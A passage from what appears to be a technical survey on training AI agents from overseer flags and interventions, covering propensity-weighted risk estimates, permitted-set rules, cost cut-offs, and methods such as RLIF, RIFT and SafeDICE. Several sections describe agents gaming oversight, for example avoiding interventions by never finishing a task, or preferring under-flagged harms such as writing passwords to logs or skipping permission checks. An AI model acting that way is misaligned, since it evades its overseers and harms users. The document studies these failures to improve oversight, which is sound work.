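This is the loss the action should contribute. A safe action is never flagged, so it always contributes ℓ₀, which is also correct. SCAR is the special case in which every propensity equals c.

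In the 10,000-action example, each flag on a file deletion gets a weight of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82, and each flag on password-writing gets 1/0.05 = 20. The 275 file-deletion flags then represent 500 unsafe actions in total, as do the 25 password-writing flags. The next table shows how many errors each method would estimate for three simple rules.

| The agent's rule | Silence counts as safe | Unbiased, c = 0.30 | Non-negative, c = 0.30 | Propensity weights | True errors |
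|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuse file deletion only | 250 | −333 | 83 | 500 | 500 |
| Refuse both unsafe kinds | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both the naive count and the unbiased formula favor refusing only file deletion. The unbiased formula does so because it estimates −417 false alarms for that rule. This time the estimate is negative because the formula assumes SCAR when it is false, not because anything has memorized the log.

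The non-negative formula happens to pick the right rule. It counts a negative estimate of false alarms as zero, so refusing to write passwords as well still lowers the error estimate from 83 to 0. But this result depends on using the true α. If the developer uses the 5.5% that most estimators would give for this log, the non-negative estimate is 45 errors for refusing only file deletion and 455 for refusing both, so the agent goes back to writing passwords.

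Checking the classifier on held-out PU data might not reveal the problem. Many PU studies use confirmed negatives, which a real developer wouldn't have, so Wang and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers by a proxy accuracy calculated from flagged and unlabeled actions. With the true α, the proxy accuracy is 100% for the correct rule and 103% for the rule that refuses only file deletion. The developer would choose the wrong rule unless they noticed that 103% is impossible and took a closer look at SCAR.

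Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If the overseer had flagged 20 or 30 password-writing actions instead of 25, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated number of unsafe ones would be 400 or 600. Bekker and colleagues give a limit on the error that doesn't depend on the propensities, but it seems too small. It assumes that each action contributes no more than an ordinary loss, although a weight of 20 can make the contribution twenty times larger. For the middle rule in the table, their limit puts the estimate within 136 errors of the truth 95% of the time, but random variation in the flags would make it miss by more than that in roughly one log in six.

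Wrong propensities have much the same effect as a wrong α. If the developer uses ê(x) in place of e(x), the estimated risk becomes r(x) · e(x)/ê(x). For example, if the overseer catches 5% of password-writing but the developer assumes it catches 10%, the estimated risk of password-writing falls from 1 to 0.5, and the agent no longer refuses it. Only the propensities of unsafe actions matter, because safe actions are never flagged.

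### Estimating the propensities during training

Bekker and Davis's method, SAR-EM, learns the classifier and the propensities together. It is an expectation-maximization method, which alternates between guessing the missing information and retraining on the guesses:

1. Start with a rough classifier and propensity model.
2. For each silent action, use both models to calculate the probability that it is unsafe, with the same formula as for updating a risk after one silent review.
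3. Retrain the classifier, counting each silent action as partly unsafe and partly safe.
4. Retrain the propensity model to separate flagged from silent actions, giving each silent action a weight equal to its probability of being unsafe.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the propensities stop changing.

Without further assumptions, this method can produce a propensity of 1 everywhere and a classifier that only predicts flags. That result fits the log perfectly but is useless. The 2018 version counters the problem by multiplying the estimated propensities by 0.9 in each round, which pushes the classifier's risk estimates up.

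The method also requires the developer to know which features affect the propensity, and these must be only some of the features the classifier uses. SCAR then holds within each group of actions that share the same values of those features. If each group contains a recognizable kind of action that is always unsafe, the probability that an action of that kind is flagged equals the propensity for the whole group. Bekker and Davis say the requirement for an always-unsafe kind in every group can be relaxed if risks and propensities vary smoothly between groups.

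The method was tested on 12 tasks of sorting newsgroup posts by topic. Three words in a post determined its chance of being labeled, which ranged from about 13% to 73%. The average F1 scores were as follows.

| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All true labels available | 0.74 |
| Known propensities | 0.69 |
| SAR-EM, estimated propensities | 0.69 |
| SCAR, known flag rate | 0.65 |
| SCAR, estimated flag rate | 0.60 |
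| Separate SCAR model for each group | 0.38 |

Estimating the propensities worked as well as knowing them, but the method was given the three words that mattered. The last row shows that training one model across all the groups helps, because separate models have too little data. In a later comparison on eight data sets, Bekker and colleagues found that even the naive method sometimes beat methods that assume SCAR. The SCAR methods aim to mark the right number of examples as positive, but with biased labels they can mark the wrong ones, which adds false alarms to the missed positives.

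*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates propensities with a neural network trained to separate labeled from unlabeled examples. A penalty keeps the sum of the network's scores close to the number of labels. The method also rescales the weights to add up to one, which cancels the error if every propensity is too low by the same factor.

One task was to recognize vehicles among photographs of vehicles and animals, given 1,000 labeled vehicles, of which 72% were airplanes and only 3% were trucks. The table gives the accuracy of three training methods. Dist-PU, a newer method, uses α to correct a tendency to classify too many examples as negative.

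| Training method | No propensity weights | Estimated propensities | True propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 76.3% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Non-negative | 82.5% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Dist-PU | 84.5% | 87.0% | 86.2% |

The share of vehicles found rose from 51% to 63% with the unbiased method and from 80% to 86% with Dist-PU, but barely changed with the non-negative method. On Alzheimer's scans, where the true propensities were unknown, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The gains also shrank when some kinds of positive examples had almost no labels.

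A network trained this way estimates g(x), which equals e(x) only if r(x) is 1. The method therefore works best when every kind of action that gets flagged is always unsafe. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, since a picture of a truck always shows a vehicle. For an agent, it means refusing any kind of action that has ever been flagged.

### What the developer has to know

In the 10,000-action example, dividing the score for password-writing by its own propensity gives 0.05/0.05 = 1, the correct risk. But the log alone isn't enough to determine that propensity, because a low score could result from either a low propensity or a low risk.

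SAR-EM could find the right value if the developer also knew that the propensity depends only on where an action's effects appear, such as in a folder or a log file, and that at least one recognizable kind of action that writes to log files is always unsafe. Password-writing has the highest flag probability in that group, so its 5% would have to be the propensity. This approach doesn't work if the propensity depends on the same details that make an action dangerous.

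The developer could also ask overseers to give a confidence score with each flag. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, assume that each labeled positive comes with such a score, meaning the probability that an example with those features is positive. Dividing the observed flag probability g(x) by this score r(x) gives the propensity e(x). Security alerts with severity levels and cases labeled by several people often provide such scores. For ranking actions by risk, the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as they rise with the true risk. Kumagai and colleagues argue that this approach avoids the restrictive assumptions of other SAR methods and the lack of theoretical guarantees for expectation-maximization methods.

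Overseers could easily misunderstand the question, though. A reviewer who flags a file deletion may be certain it was unsafe because the user phoned to say so. But if the log doesn't record the call and half of all deletions with the same features are harmless, the reviewer should still give a confidence score of 50%, not 100%.

Without confidence scores, the developer needs to directly measure either the true risk, by auditing password-writing actions, or the propensity, by testing the overseer. All the propensity-based methods also require e(x) to be above zero for every kind of unsafe action. If the overseer never flagged password-writing, there would be no flag to weight, and the classifier would learn to treat writing passwords to logs as safe.

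## From estimated risk to a set of permitted actions

The agent needs a rule for turning a classifier's risk estimates into a set of permitted actions. Two simple rules don't use probabilities. They start from a list of hypotheses, each of which divides all actions into safe and unsafe. A hypothesis is consistent with the flags if it marks every flagged action as unsafe. Usually many consistent hypotheses disagree about the unflagged actions, so the agent has to decide which of those actions to permit.

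### The largest permitted set

In *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002) proposed choosing the consistent hypothesis that marks the fewest unlabeled cases as positive. One of their examples is using a person's bookmarks to find more web pages on the same topic. If an agent's flagged actions are the positives, this rule permits the largest set of actions that any consistent hypothesis allows.

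This sounds reckless, but Liu and colleagues proved that it is accurate under certain conditions. They rewrote the share of all actions that a hypothesis gets wrong as

error = refused share − α + 2 · (share that is unsafe but permitted).

A hypothesis's total error is its false alarms plus its false-safe errors. This equals the share of actions it refuses, minus the share that are unsafe (α), plus twice its false-safe errors. A hypothesis that refuses every action in a large, representative set of flags probably refuses nearly all unsafe actions and so makes few false-safe errors. Since α is the same for every hypothesis, the one among these that refuses the smallest share of actions has close to the lowest error. The agent can find it without knowing α.

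The theorem, which Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) restate in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, assumes SCAR and a list that includes the correct hypothesis. The list must also not be too flexible, as measured by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of actions that the hypotheses can divide in every possible way. The agent needs more flagged and unlabeled actions when the list is more flexible.

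In the 10,000-action example, suppose each hypothesis marks whole kinds of action. Both unsafe kinds include flagged actions, so the rule refuses both and permits exactly the 9,000 safe actions. If the hypotheses could mark any combination of individual log entries, the rule would refuse only the 300 flagged actions and permit the other 700 unsafe ones.

The rule can succeed here even though the example violates SCAR. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) proves that the rule also works under SAR, but it needs more flags if they underrepresent some unsafe actions. Password-writing accounts for half of the unsafe actions but only a twelfth of the flags, so it is underrepresented by a factor of six, and the same guarantee takes roughly six times as many flags. If the overseer never flags some type of unsafe action, no number of flags is enough.

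Covering every flag is a poor aim if some flags are mistaken or no hypothesis is exactly right. For such cases, Liu and colleagues require the hypothesis to cover only a chosen share of the flags, though they admit that a good share is hard to choose. With a 90% target, an agent in the example could refuse only file deletion, which covers 92% of the flags, and continue writing passwords. Liu and colleagues also expect the search for the best hypothesis to be difficult in practice, so they introduce the spy technique as a substitute.

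If no hypothesis is exactly right and α is unknown, the accuracy guarantee fails even under SCAR. Mansouri and Ben-David show this with a single kind of case. For an agent, it could be an action that is unsafe either 10% or 90% of the time. The flagged actions and a separate sample of all actions would look identical either way. Whether the agent permits or refuses the action, it will be wrong 90% of the time in one of the two situations, where the opposite choice would be wrong only 10% of the time.

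### The cautious rule

The agent can instead permit an action only if it is safe under every consistent hypothesis. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) calls such cases guaranteed safe. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) built a learning algorithm called SABRE on this rule in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. SABRE never takes an unsafe action, even during training, if the list contains the correct hypothesis and the agent has some behavior known to be safe, such as standing still for a cleaning robot. But it relies on an overseer who labels actions as safe or unsafe on request, whereas flags only identify unsafe actions.

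With flags alone, the cautious rule may permit no actions. For example, if a robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid where each cell is either safe or unsafe to enter, there are at first 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. A flag on one corner cell rules out half of them, but all 25 cells could still be unsafe, and no further flag can rule that out. The table shows how other information helps.

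| What the agent knows besides the flag | Cells permitted by the largest-set rule | Cells permitted by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0 |
| 17 other cells are safe | 24 | 17 |
| The unsafe cells form one solid rectangle | 24 | 0 |
| They form one rectangle, and the center cell is safe | 24 | 9 |
| They form one rectangle, at most 2 × 2 cells | 24 | 21 |

The number 17 comes from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018). On a grid of this size, four demonstrations of safe routes left 256 possible unsafe sets, so they had determined whether each of 17 cells was safe.

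Knowing that the unsafe area is a rectangle doesn't show that any cell is safe, because the rectangle could cover the whole grid. But any rectangle that contains the flagged corner and a cell in the 3 × 3 block at the opposite corner also contains the center. So if the center is confirmed safe, all nine cells in that block are safe. A limit on the rectangle's size also shows that some cells are safe, even when none has been confirmed safe.

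A limit on the unsafe rate can have the same effect, but small errors in the limit can greatly change which actions are permitted. When α is known, Mansouri and colleagues discard hypotheses that mark too many cases as positive. In the 10,000-action example, suppose the 9,000 safe actions fall into 90 kinds of 100 actions each, and every kind is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the developer knows that at most 10% of actions are unsafe, the two flagged kinds account for all of them, and the cautious rule permits everything else. With a limit of 11%, any one of the 90 kinds could also be unsafe, so the rule permits nothing.

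*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines confirmed-safe examples with a restricted list of hypotheses. It assumes that behavior is safe if the averages of certain quantities stay below fixed limits. For a car, one such quantity might be the time it spends too close to other vehicles. A mixture of two safe ways of driving is then also safe, because its average lies between theirs. The method permits every mixture of the demonstrations. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed to be safe.

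The mistakes an agent can make also depend on whether its examples are flags or confirmed-safe cases. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study the closure, which is the set of cases that every hypothesis consistent with the examples marks as positive. If the correct hypothesis is among those considered, everything in the closure is positive. An agent that permits only the closure then makes no false-safe errors, provided the positive examples are confirmed-safe cases. If they are flags, an agent that refuses only the closure never raises a false alarm, and all its errors are false-safe ones.

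Refusing only the closure can be less cautious than choosing the largest permitted set. Chou and colleagues reduced their 256 possible unsafe sets to three by also using routes they inferred to be unsafe. They could then tell that at least one of two particular cells was unsafe, but not which. Neither cell is in the closure, so an agent that refused only the closure would enter both. Under the largest-set rule, it would refuse one, chosen arbitrarily, and under the cautious rule it would refuse both.

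### The case for each rule

The largest permitted set makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo and overseers flag every important kind of danger. Users may well turn off a safeguard that blocks almost everything. Researchers who infer safety constraints from expert demonstrations tend to make a similar choice. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their methods generally look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains what the experts did.

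The cautious rule is better when a single mistake could be irreversible. It also doesn't depend on the flag propensity, because it never treats the absence of a flag as evidence of safety. It still depends on the list of hypotheses, so if the unsafe cells formed an L-shape and the developer had assumed a rectangle, the rule could permit some of them.

Some designers aim for a point between the two. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes a program that labels a simulated robot's situation as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to write a program that wrongly labels 10% to 30% of safe samples as unsafe, and a draft that mislabeled 40% received feedback that it was too conservative. In the 10,000-action example, this target would mean 900 to 2,700 false alarms. A developer needs confirmed-safe samples to check whether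 a program meets the target.

### A cut-off based on costs

A fixed share of false alarms takes no account of how much harm a missed danger would do. With risk estimates, the developer can compare the harm directly with the value of acting. Let V be the value of taking a safe action instead of refusing it, and let L be the loss from taking an unsafe one. An action with risk r then brings (1 − r)V − rL on average, while refusing it brings nothing. The agent should act if

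r ≤ V / (V + L).

The cut-off is the conventional 50% if an unsafe action does as much harm (L) as a safe one does good (V), and 1% if the harm is 99 times the good.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Elkan criticizes the cost table in a well-known data set on German loans, which lists a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, so the entries should be equal. A developer would make a related mistake by counting V as a gain when the agent takes a safe action and again as a loss when it refuses one. If L is 99 times V, this would raise the cut-off from 1% to about 2%.

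V should also be measured against the agent's next-best option, not against giving up on the task. A blocked agent can usually complete the task another way, so V is often small and the cut-off should be strict.

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) sets out a version of the same formula for approving manufacturing capabilities, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies one to donor kidneys. In the main kidney results, wrongly taking a kidney out of the normal order of offers counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so a kidney stays in the normal order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

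Meeting a strict cut-off can take a great deal of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks an AI model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and at least 92,097 to rule out a rate of 0.01%.

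### How a wrong propensity moves the cut-off

A cut-off applies to the estimated risk, so any bias in the estimate changes the true risk that the agent accepts. If the developer uses ê in place of the true propensity e, then

highest true risk permitted = stated limit · ê / e,

up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose the stated limit is 1% and the developer divides every flag probability by 0.55, the flag rate that most estimators would give for the 10,000-action example. An action then passes if its flag probability is at most 0.55%. If its true propensity is 0.05, as it is for password-writing, its true risk can be as high as 11%. If L is 99 times V, an action with that risk loses ten times V on average. At a propensity of 0.01, an action with a true risk of 55% can pass, and below 0.0055, an action could be unsafe every time and still pass.

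Writing passwords to logs has an estimated risk of 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so it would not pass the 1% limit. An agent with a 10% limit would keep doing it, and 10% is the right cut-off when an unsafe action does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good.

The developer can prevent this by dividing the flag probability by the lowest plausible propensity instead of an average. If that propensity is 0.05, an action meets the 1% limit only if its flag probability is at most 0.05%. By the rule of three, the developer again needs about 6,000 unflagged actions to show this.

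### Choosing the best permitted action

In the 10,000-action example, an agent that refuses file deletion but permits password-writing has a permitted set of 9,500 actions, of which 500, or 5.3%, are unsafe. If it picked permitted actions at random, 5.3% of its choices would be unsafe. But an agent usually compares several candidates and takes the one that does most for its task. If unsafe actions always pay more than safe ones, it takes an unsafe action whenever there is one among the candidates. With n candidates drawn at random from the permitted set, the probability of this is

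1 − (1 − 500/9,500)ⁿ.

| Candidates compared | Probability of taking an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

This selection effect is weaker if only some unsafe actions have higher rewards than safe ones. If one in ten password-writing actions had a higher reward than any safe action and the rest had about the same reward as safe ones, an agent choosing among 20 candidates would take an unsafe action 14% of the time, still nearly three times as often as if it chose at random. If unsafe actions had lower rewards than safe ones, the agent would hardly ever take them, even without a safety rule.

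There is some reason to expect that unsafe actions often bring more reward. Chou and colleagues inferred which routes were unsafe by reasoning that an expert who takes a long route must have had a reason not to take a shorter one. If the shorter route breaks no known rule, it must break an unknown one. This inference requires an expert who chooses nearly the best safe route, and it requires knowing what the expert is trying to minimize. Similarly, a software agent's quickest way to finish a task may be to skip a permission check or write a password where another program can read it.

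Subtracting the expected harm from each action's value reduces the problem only as far as the risk estimates are accurate. In the example, the agent would estimate the risk of writing passwords at 9% instead of 100%, so it could still choose that action for a large enough gain in speed.

The selection effect also limits what Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees, because the theorem concerns the average error over actions like those in the log. If only 1% of permitted actions are unsafe but they have the highest rewards, an agent that chooses among 20 candidates will take an unsafe one 18% of the time. To keep that figure at 1%, no more than about 0.05% of the permitted actions could be unsafe, or roughly 5 in 9,500. A more capable agent can compare more candidates, so a permitted set that was acceptable for one agent may be too risky for its successor.

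## Learning policies from interventions and unlabeled behavior

An agent usually takes many actions to finish a task, and an early one can determine how safe the later ones are. Suppose a software agent turns off a project's backups, works for ten more steps and then deletes a folder. The overseer flags only the deletion. Turning off the backups was the more serious mistake, because anyone could have restored the folder if they had been on. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from driving, in which a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid getting into that situation, not only to brake hard at the last moment.

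An overseer's silence is also harder to interpret, because the overseer may be right that an action does no harm in itself even though it leads to a state from which harm is unavoidable. For example, a spacecraft that descends fast at high altitude breaks no rule about its speed near the ground, but it may soon be unable to slow down in time.

### Costs over a whole task

Researchers usually describe such problems as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state, which is everything about its situation that matters for what happens next, and chooses an action. The action brings some reward and some safety cost, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget b:

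maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward (not the true risk r(x)), and c is the cost. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later steps count slightly less.

The constraint limits an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause rare disasters. Suppose the constraint allows an average of 0.1 unsafe actions per task, with no discounting. A policy that takes ten unsafe actions in one task out of a hundred and none in the others satisfies it.

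An action's long-term cost is its own cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows. Turning off the backups may have no immediate cost but a high long-term cost. In the textbook problem the agent can observe the costs, but an agent under oversight has to infer them from interventions, examples of unsafe behavior, or safe demonstrations.

### Training an agent to avoid interventions

When a person can take over from a robot, the simplest approach is to train the robot to copy what the person does after taking over. A robot trained this way may learn to correct mistakes without learning to avoid them. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) therefore also uses the timing of the takeovers. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning, treats the robot's behavior as acceptable whenever the person does not take over.

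According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), the method marks a stretch of behavior as bad starting shortly before the person takes over, because people need time to react. The stretch ends shortly before they hand control back, because the robot is still in trouble while they are rescuing it. Everything outside that stretch counts as good enough. Zhang and Guo also labeled the steps before a violation as unsafe, but they left the rest unlabeled. The difference matters if the person is inattentive. The driving study marked bad stretches in the same way, but chose not to train its system with methods of this kind because they work well only when people intervene consistently.

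Korkmaz and Bıyık try to extract more from silence by modeling when a person bothers to intervene. RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, uses a much simpler signal. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and in RLIF the interventions are the only source of reward:

1. Run the current policy while a person watches.
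2. Give a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step.
3. Add all the steps to the training data, including those in which the person was in control.
4. Retrain the policy to maximize total reward, and repeat.

Because the algorithm adds up later rewards, it can assign a low value to an action that nobody flagged. If turning off the backups always leads to an intervention ten steps later, its long-term value is −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90, while the value of leaving them on is 0. A classifier that scores each action separately would not capture this connection.

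RLIF treats a step without an intervention as the best possible outcome, since no step can earn a reward above 0. But it doesn't need the person to be good at the task. Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. They assume only that people are more likely to intervene when the robot's action is worse.

The simulated overseers closely satisfied this assumption. An overseer intervened with a probability of about 95% when its own action would have been clearly better than the robot's, and about 5% otherwise. If the chance that the overseer's action was clearly better started at 10%, seeing no intervention would lower it to 0.6%. The table compares results with this kind of overseer, with one that intervened at random, and with HG-DAgger, which copies the person's corrections. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

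| Simulated task | Overseer's own skill | RLIF, informed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

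With informed interventions, overseers who could barely walk or hop themselves trained robots to do so very well. The interventions in the random column carry no information about mistakes, yet RLIF did nearly as well with them on the walker when the overseer was skilled. It must have learned from something else there, perhaps the overseer's own moves, which were also in the training data. The timing of interventions mattered most when those moves were poor.

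RLIF also worked with a real person overseeing a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time. In both tasks, the person was watching for failure at the task itself, and an overseer who watches only for danger gives much less information.

### When many policies avoid interventions

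*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows what goes wrong in that case. A policy's intervention rate is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, multiplied by the probability that the overseer intervenes there, and summed over all states and actions.

If the agent may choose its actions at random, a mixture of two such lists is the list of some other policy. The set of all possible lists is therefore a solid shape with flat sides, called a polytope. The intervention rate changes steadily in one direction across this shape, as height does across a solid standing on a table. The policies with the fewest interventions therefore form a corner, an edge or a whole side, just as the solid's lowest points do. Each of these is called a face.

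Pronovost and colleagues call an intervention strategy informative if the policies on its face all do about equally well at the task. When the overseer stops every action except the best one, the face is a single point, and avoiding interventions is enough to find the best policy. If the overseer blocks only one action in one state, the face contains a huge number of policies, many of them useless.

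They also show that if at least one policy avoids all interventions, the policies on the face never take an action that could draw an intervention or that leads to a state where one is unavoidable. An overseer who objects only to fast descents near the ground therefore also rules out some fast descents higher up. But this works only if the overseer reacts to the harm at some point.

Their main example is a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a landing area. The overseer intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid interventions by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away. Its training algorithm includes a bonus for varied behavior, so among the policies that avoid interventions, it favors the most random ones, whether or not they land. A software agent could similarly avoid every flag by never finishing a task.

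The remedy they propose, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), needs a starting policy that already knows something about the task, for example from imitating demonstrations. RIFT gives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, as RLIF does, but it subtracts a small penalty when the new policy departs from the starting one. It maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · Dₜ)],

where φ is the probability of an intervention, Dₜ measures how much the new policy's choices in that state differ from the starting policy's, and ω sets the strength of the penalty. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy by this measure never has a higher intervention rate than the starting one, and has a lower rate unless the starting policy was already on the face.

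They varied how informative the interventions were by changing how large a mistake had to be before the overseer intervened. In the spacecraft task, where a successful landing requires 200 points, the overseer intervened when an action was more than 1, 3 or 5 points worse than the best one. RLIF did well with the strictest overseer and worse with the more tolerant ones. RIFT improved on the starting policy at all three levels, and its lead over RLIF was largest with tolerant overseers and good starting policies. RIFT also did better than RLIF on a simulated running robot, which bounced up and down and moved forward slowly under RLIF.

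Further tests made the spacecraft's overseer late or unreliable. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts immediately and without mistakes | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the moments that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of those moments | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 80% of good landings by mistake | 47% | 92% |
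| Stops 99% of good landings by mistake | 59% | 61% |

RIFT's tolerance of missed interventions is impressive, but the misses were mild because SCAR held, meaning that every moment that called for a stop had the same chance of getting one. Missing 99% of the stops shrinks an average penalty of −1 to −0.01, which is still negative. A bad descent can also last many steps, and an overseer with a 1% chance of reacting at each step would still stop a 20-step descent 18% of the time.

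Missed violations do more damage when some kinds are missed more often than others. With the propensities from the 10,000-action example, deleting a file outside the agent's folder draws 0.55 flags on average, while writing ten passwords to logs draws 0.50. An agent trained to minimize flags would therefore choose writing the ten passwords over deleting the file.

Mistaken stops hurt RIFT more than missed ones because each stop ended the run, so the agent rarely saw what came later. When Pronovost and colleagues had the algorithm treat a stop as the end of all future reward, the policy learned to avoid interventions even with no penalty for them, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by having the algorithm estimate what would have followed the stop.

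All the overseers in these experiments were simulated. Besides the interventions, RIFT's only source of information is its starting policy. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues used a starting policy that had learned only from interventions. That policy landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

### Imitating unlabeled behavior without the unsafe part

Training by trial and error can be too dangerous even with someone watching, so another group of methods learns entirely from existing records. The developer has a few trajectories (records of whole tasks) marked as unsafe and many unlabeled ones, with no rewards or costs. These methods assume that most of the unlabeled behavior accomplishes the task well, so the agent imitates it while trying to leave out the unsafe part.

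Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, assume that the unlabeled data are a mixture of safe and unsafe behavior, and that the hidden unsafe behavior looks like the labeled kind. Subtracting the right amount of labeled behavior then leaves the safe part:

safe = (unlabeled − α · unsafe) / (1 − α).

Each word here stands for a distribution over states and actions, and α is the unsafe share of the unlabeled data. This is SCAR applied to whole trajectories. Training has four steps:

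1. Train a classifier to separate the labeled unsafe behavior from the unlabeled behavior.
2. Use its scores to find the largest α that can be subtracted without making any part of the result negative.
3. Find the policy whose behavior over time comes closest to the remainder.
4. Train the agent to imitate the unlabeled actions, giving more weight to those that this policy would take more often.

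The value in step 2 is the upper limit that most estimators of α produce. Jang and colleagues bound the resulting error. If some unsafe behavior is at most ε times as common among safe trajectories as among unsafe ones, they conclude that the estimated safe behavior differs from the real safe behavior by at most ε/(1 + ε), on a scale from 0 to 1. Their proof contains a sign error, and correcting it changes the bound to ε. The difference between the two bounds is negligible when ε is small, as Jang and colleagues expect it to be.

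The next table shows how often the trained policies violated the safety limits. The labeled sets contained 10 to 80 unsafe trajectories, and the unlabeled sets contained 2,000 to 5,000 trajectories. The last column is for COptiDICE, a method that also had the true rewards and costs.

| Simulated task | Imitating all unlabeled data | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 48% | 34% | 6% |
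| Two-legged walker | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Four-legged robot | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 38% | 21% | 32% |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | 49% | 30% | 58% |

SafeDICE reduced violations on every task but eliminated them only on the walker task. On the pole task, the average cost fell from 184 to 155, while the average over the worst tenth of runs rose slightly, from 393 to 404. Jang and colleagues explain that the cart sometimes starts where a violation is unavoidable. On the button task, the policy also earned less reward because the safe behavior in the data earned less.

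SafeDICE would do much worse with a selective overseer. Applied to single actions in the 10,000-action example, it would estimate α at 5.5% and remove all the file deletions but only 9% of the password-writing. Removing these actions raises the share of those that remain, so the trained agent would write passwords in 4.8% of its actions, down from 5%.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, avoid estimating α by comparing groups of trajectories. A single unlabeled trajectory may be as unsafe as a labeled one, but if half of the unlabeled trajectories are safe, a random group of eight contains at least one safe trajectory 99.6% of the time. If all unsafe trajectories have similar costs, that group should have a lower total cost than a group of eight unsafe ones. SafeMIL trains a model to assign a cost to each action so that the unsafe groups have higher total costs. The agent then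 imitates the unlabeled trajectories, giving more weight to those with low estimated costs. SafeMIL therefore assumes only that unlabeled trajectories are safer on average than labeled ones, which is a weaker assumption than that they are all safe.

The researchers tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks, using groups of 128 and, for each task, 50 unsafe and 200 unlabeled trajectories. In three tasks, a robot had to move as fast as possible within a speed limit. In the other three, it had to circle an area, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. SafeMIL had the lowest cost on all three speed tasks and on the goal task. On the circling task, its cost was 39 higher than that of a policy trained with true rewards and costs, while a simpler method that ranked every unlabeled trajectory above every unsafe one was only 5 higher. SafeMIL also did somewhat worse than the best alternative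 on the button task.

The unlabeled trajectories in that study came from the two extremes, with either very low or very high costs. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, used the same six tasks but included trajectories with costs in between, which is more realistic. Their new method, OSIL, has three parts that train together:

1. A cost model compares pairs of trajectories, one unsafe and one unlabeled. The training label always states that the unsafe one costs more. The model also learns to treat actions from the same short stretch as similar.
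2. A second model estimates the long-term cost of each action, so that an early action is charged for the harm it leads to.
3. The policy learns to imitate the unlabeled data while keeping its long-term cost low. The weight on safety increases when the policy's choices look more costly than those in the data.

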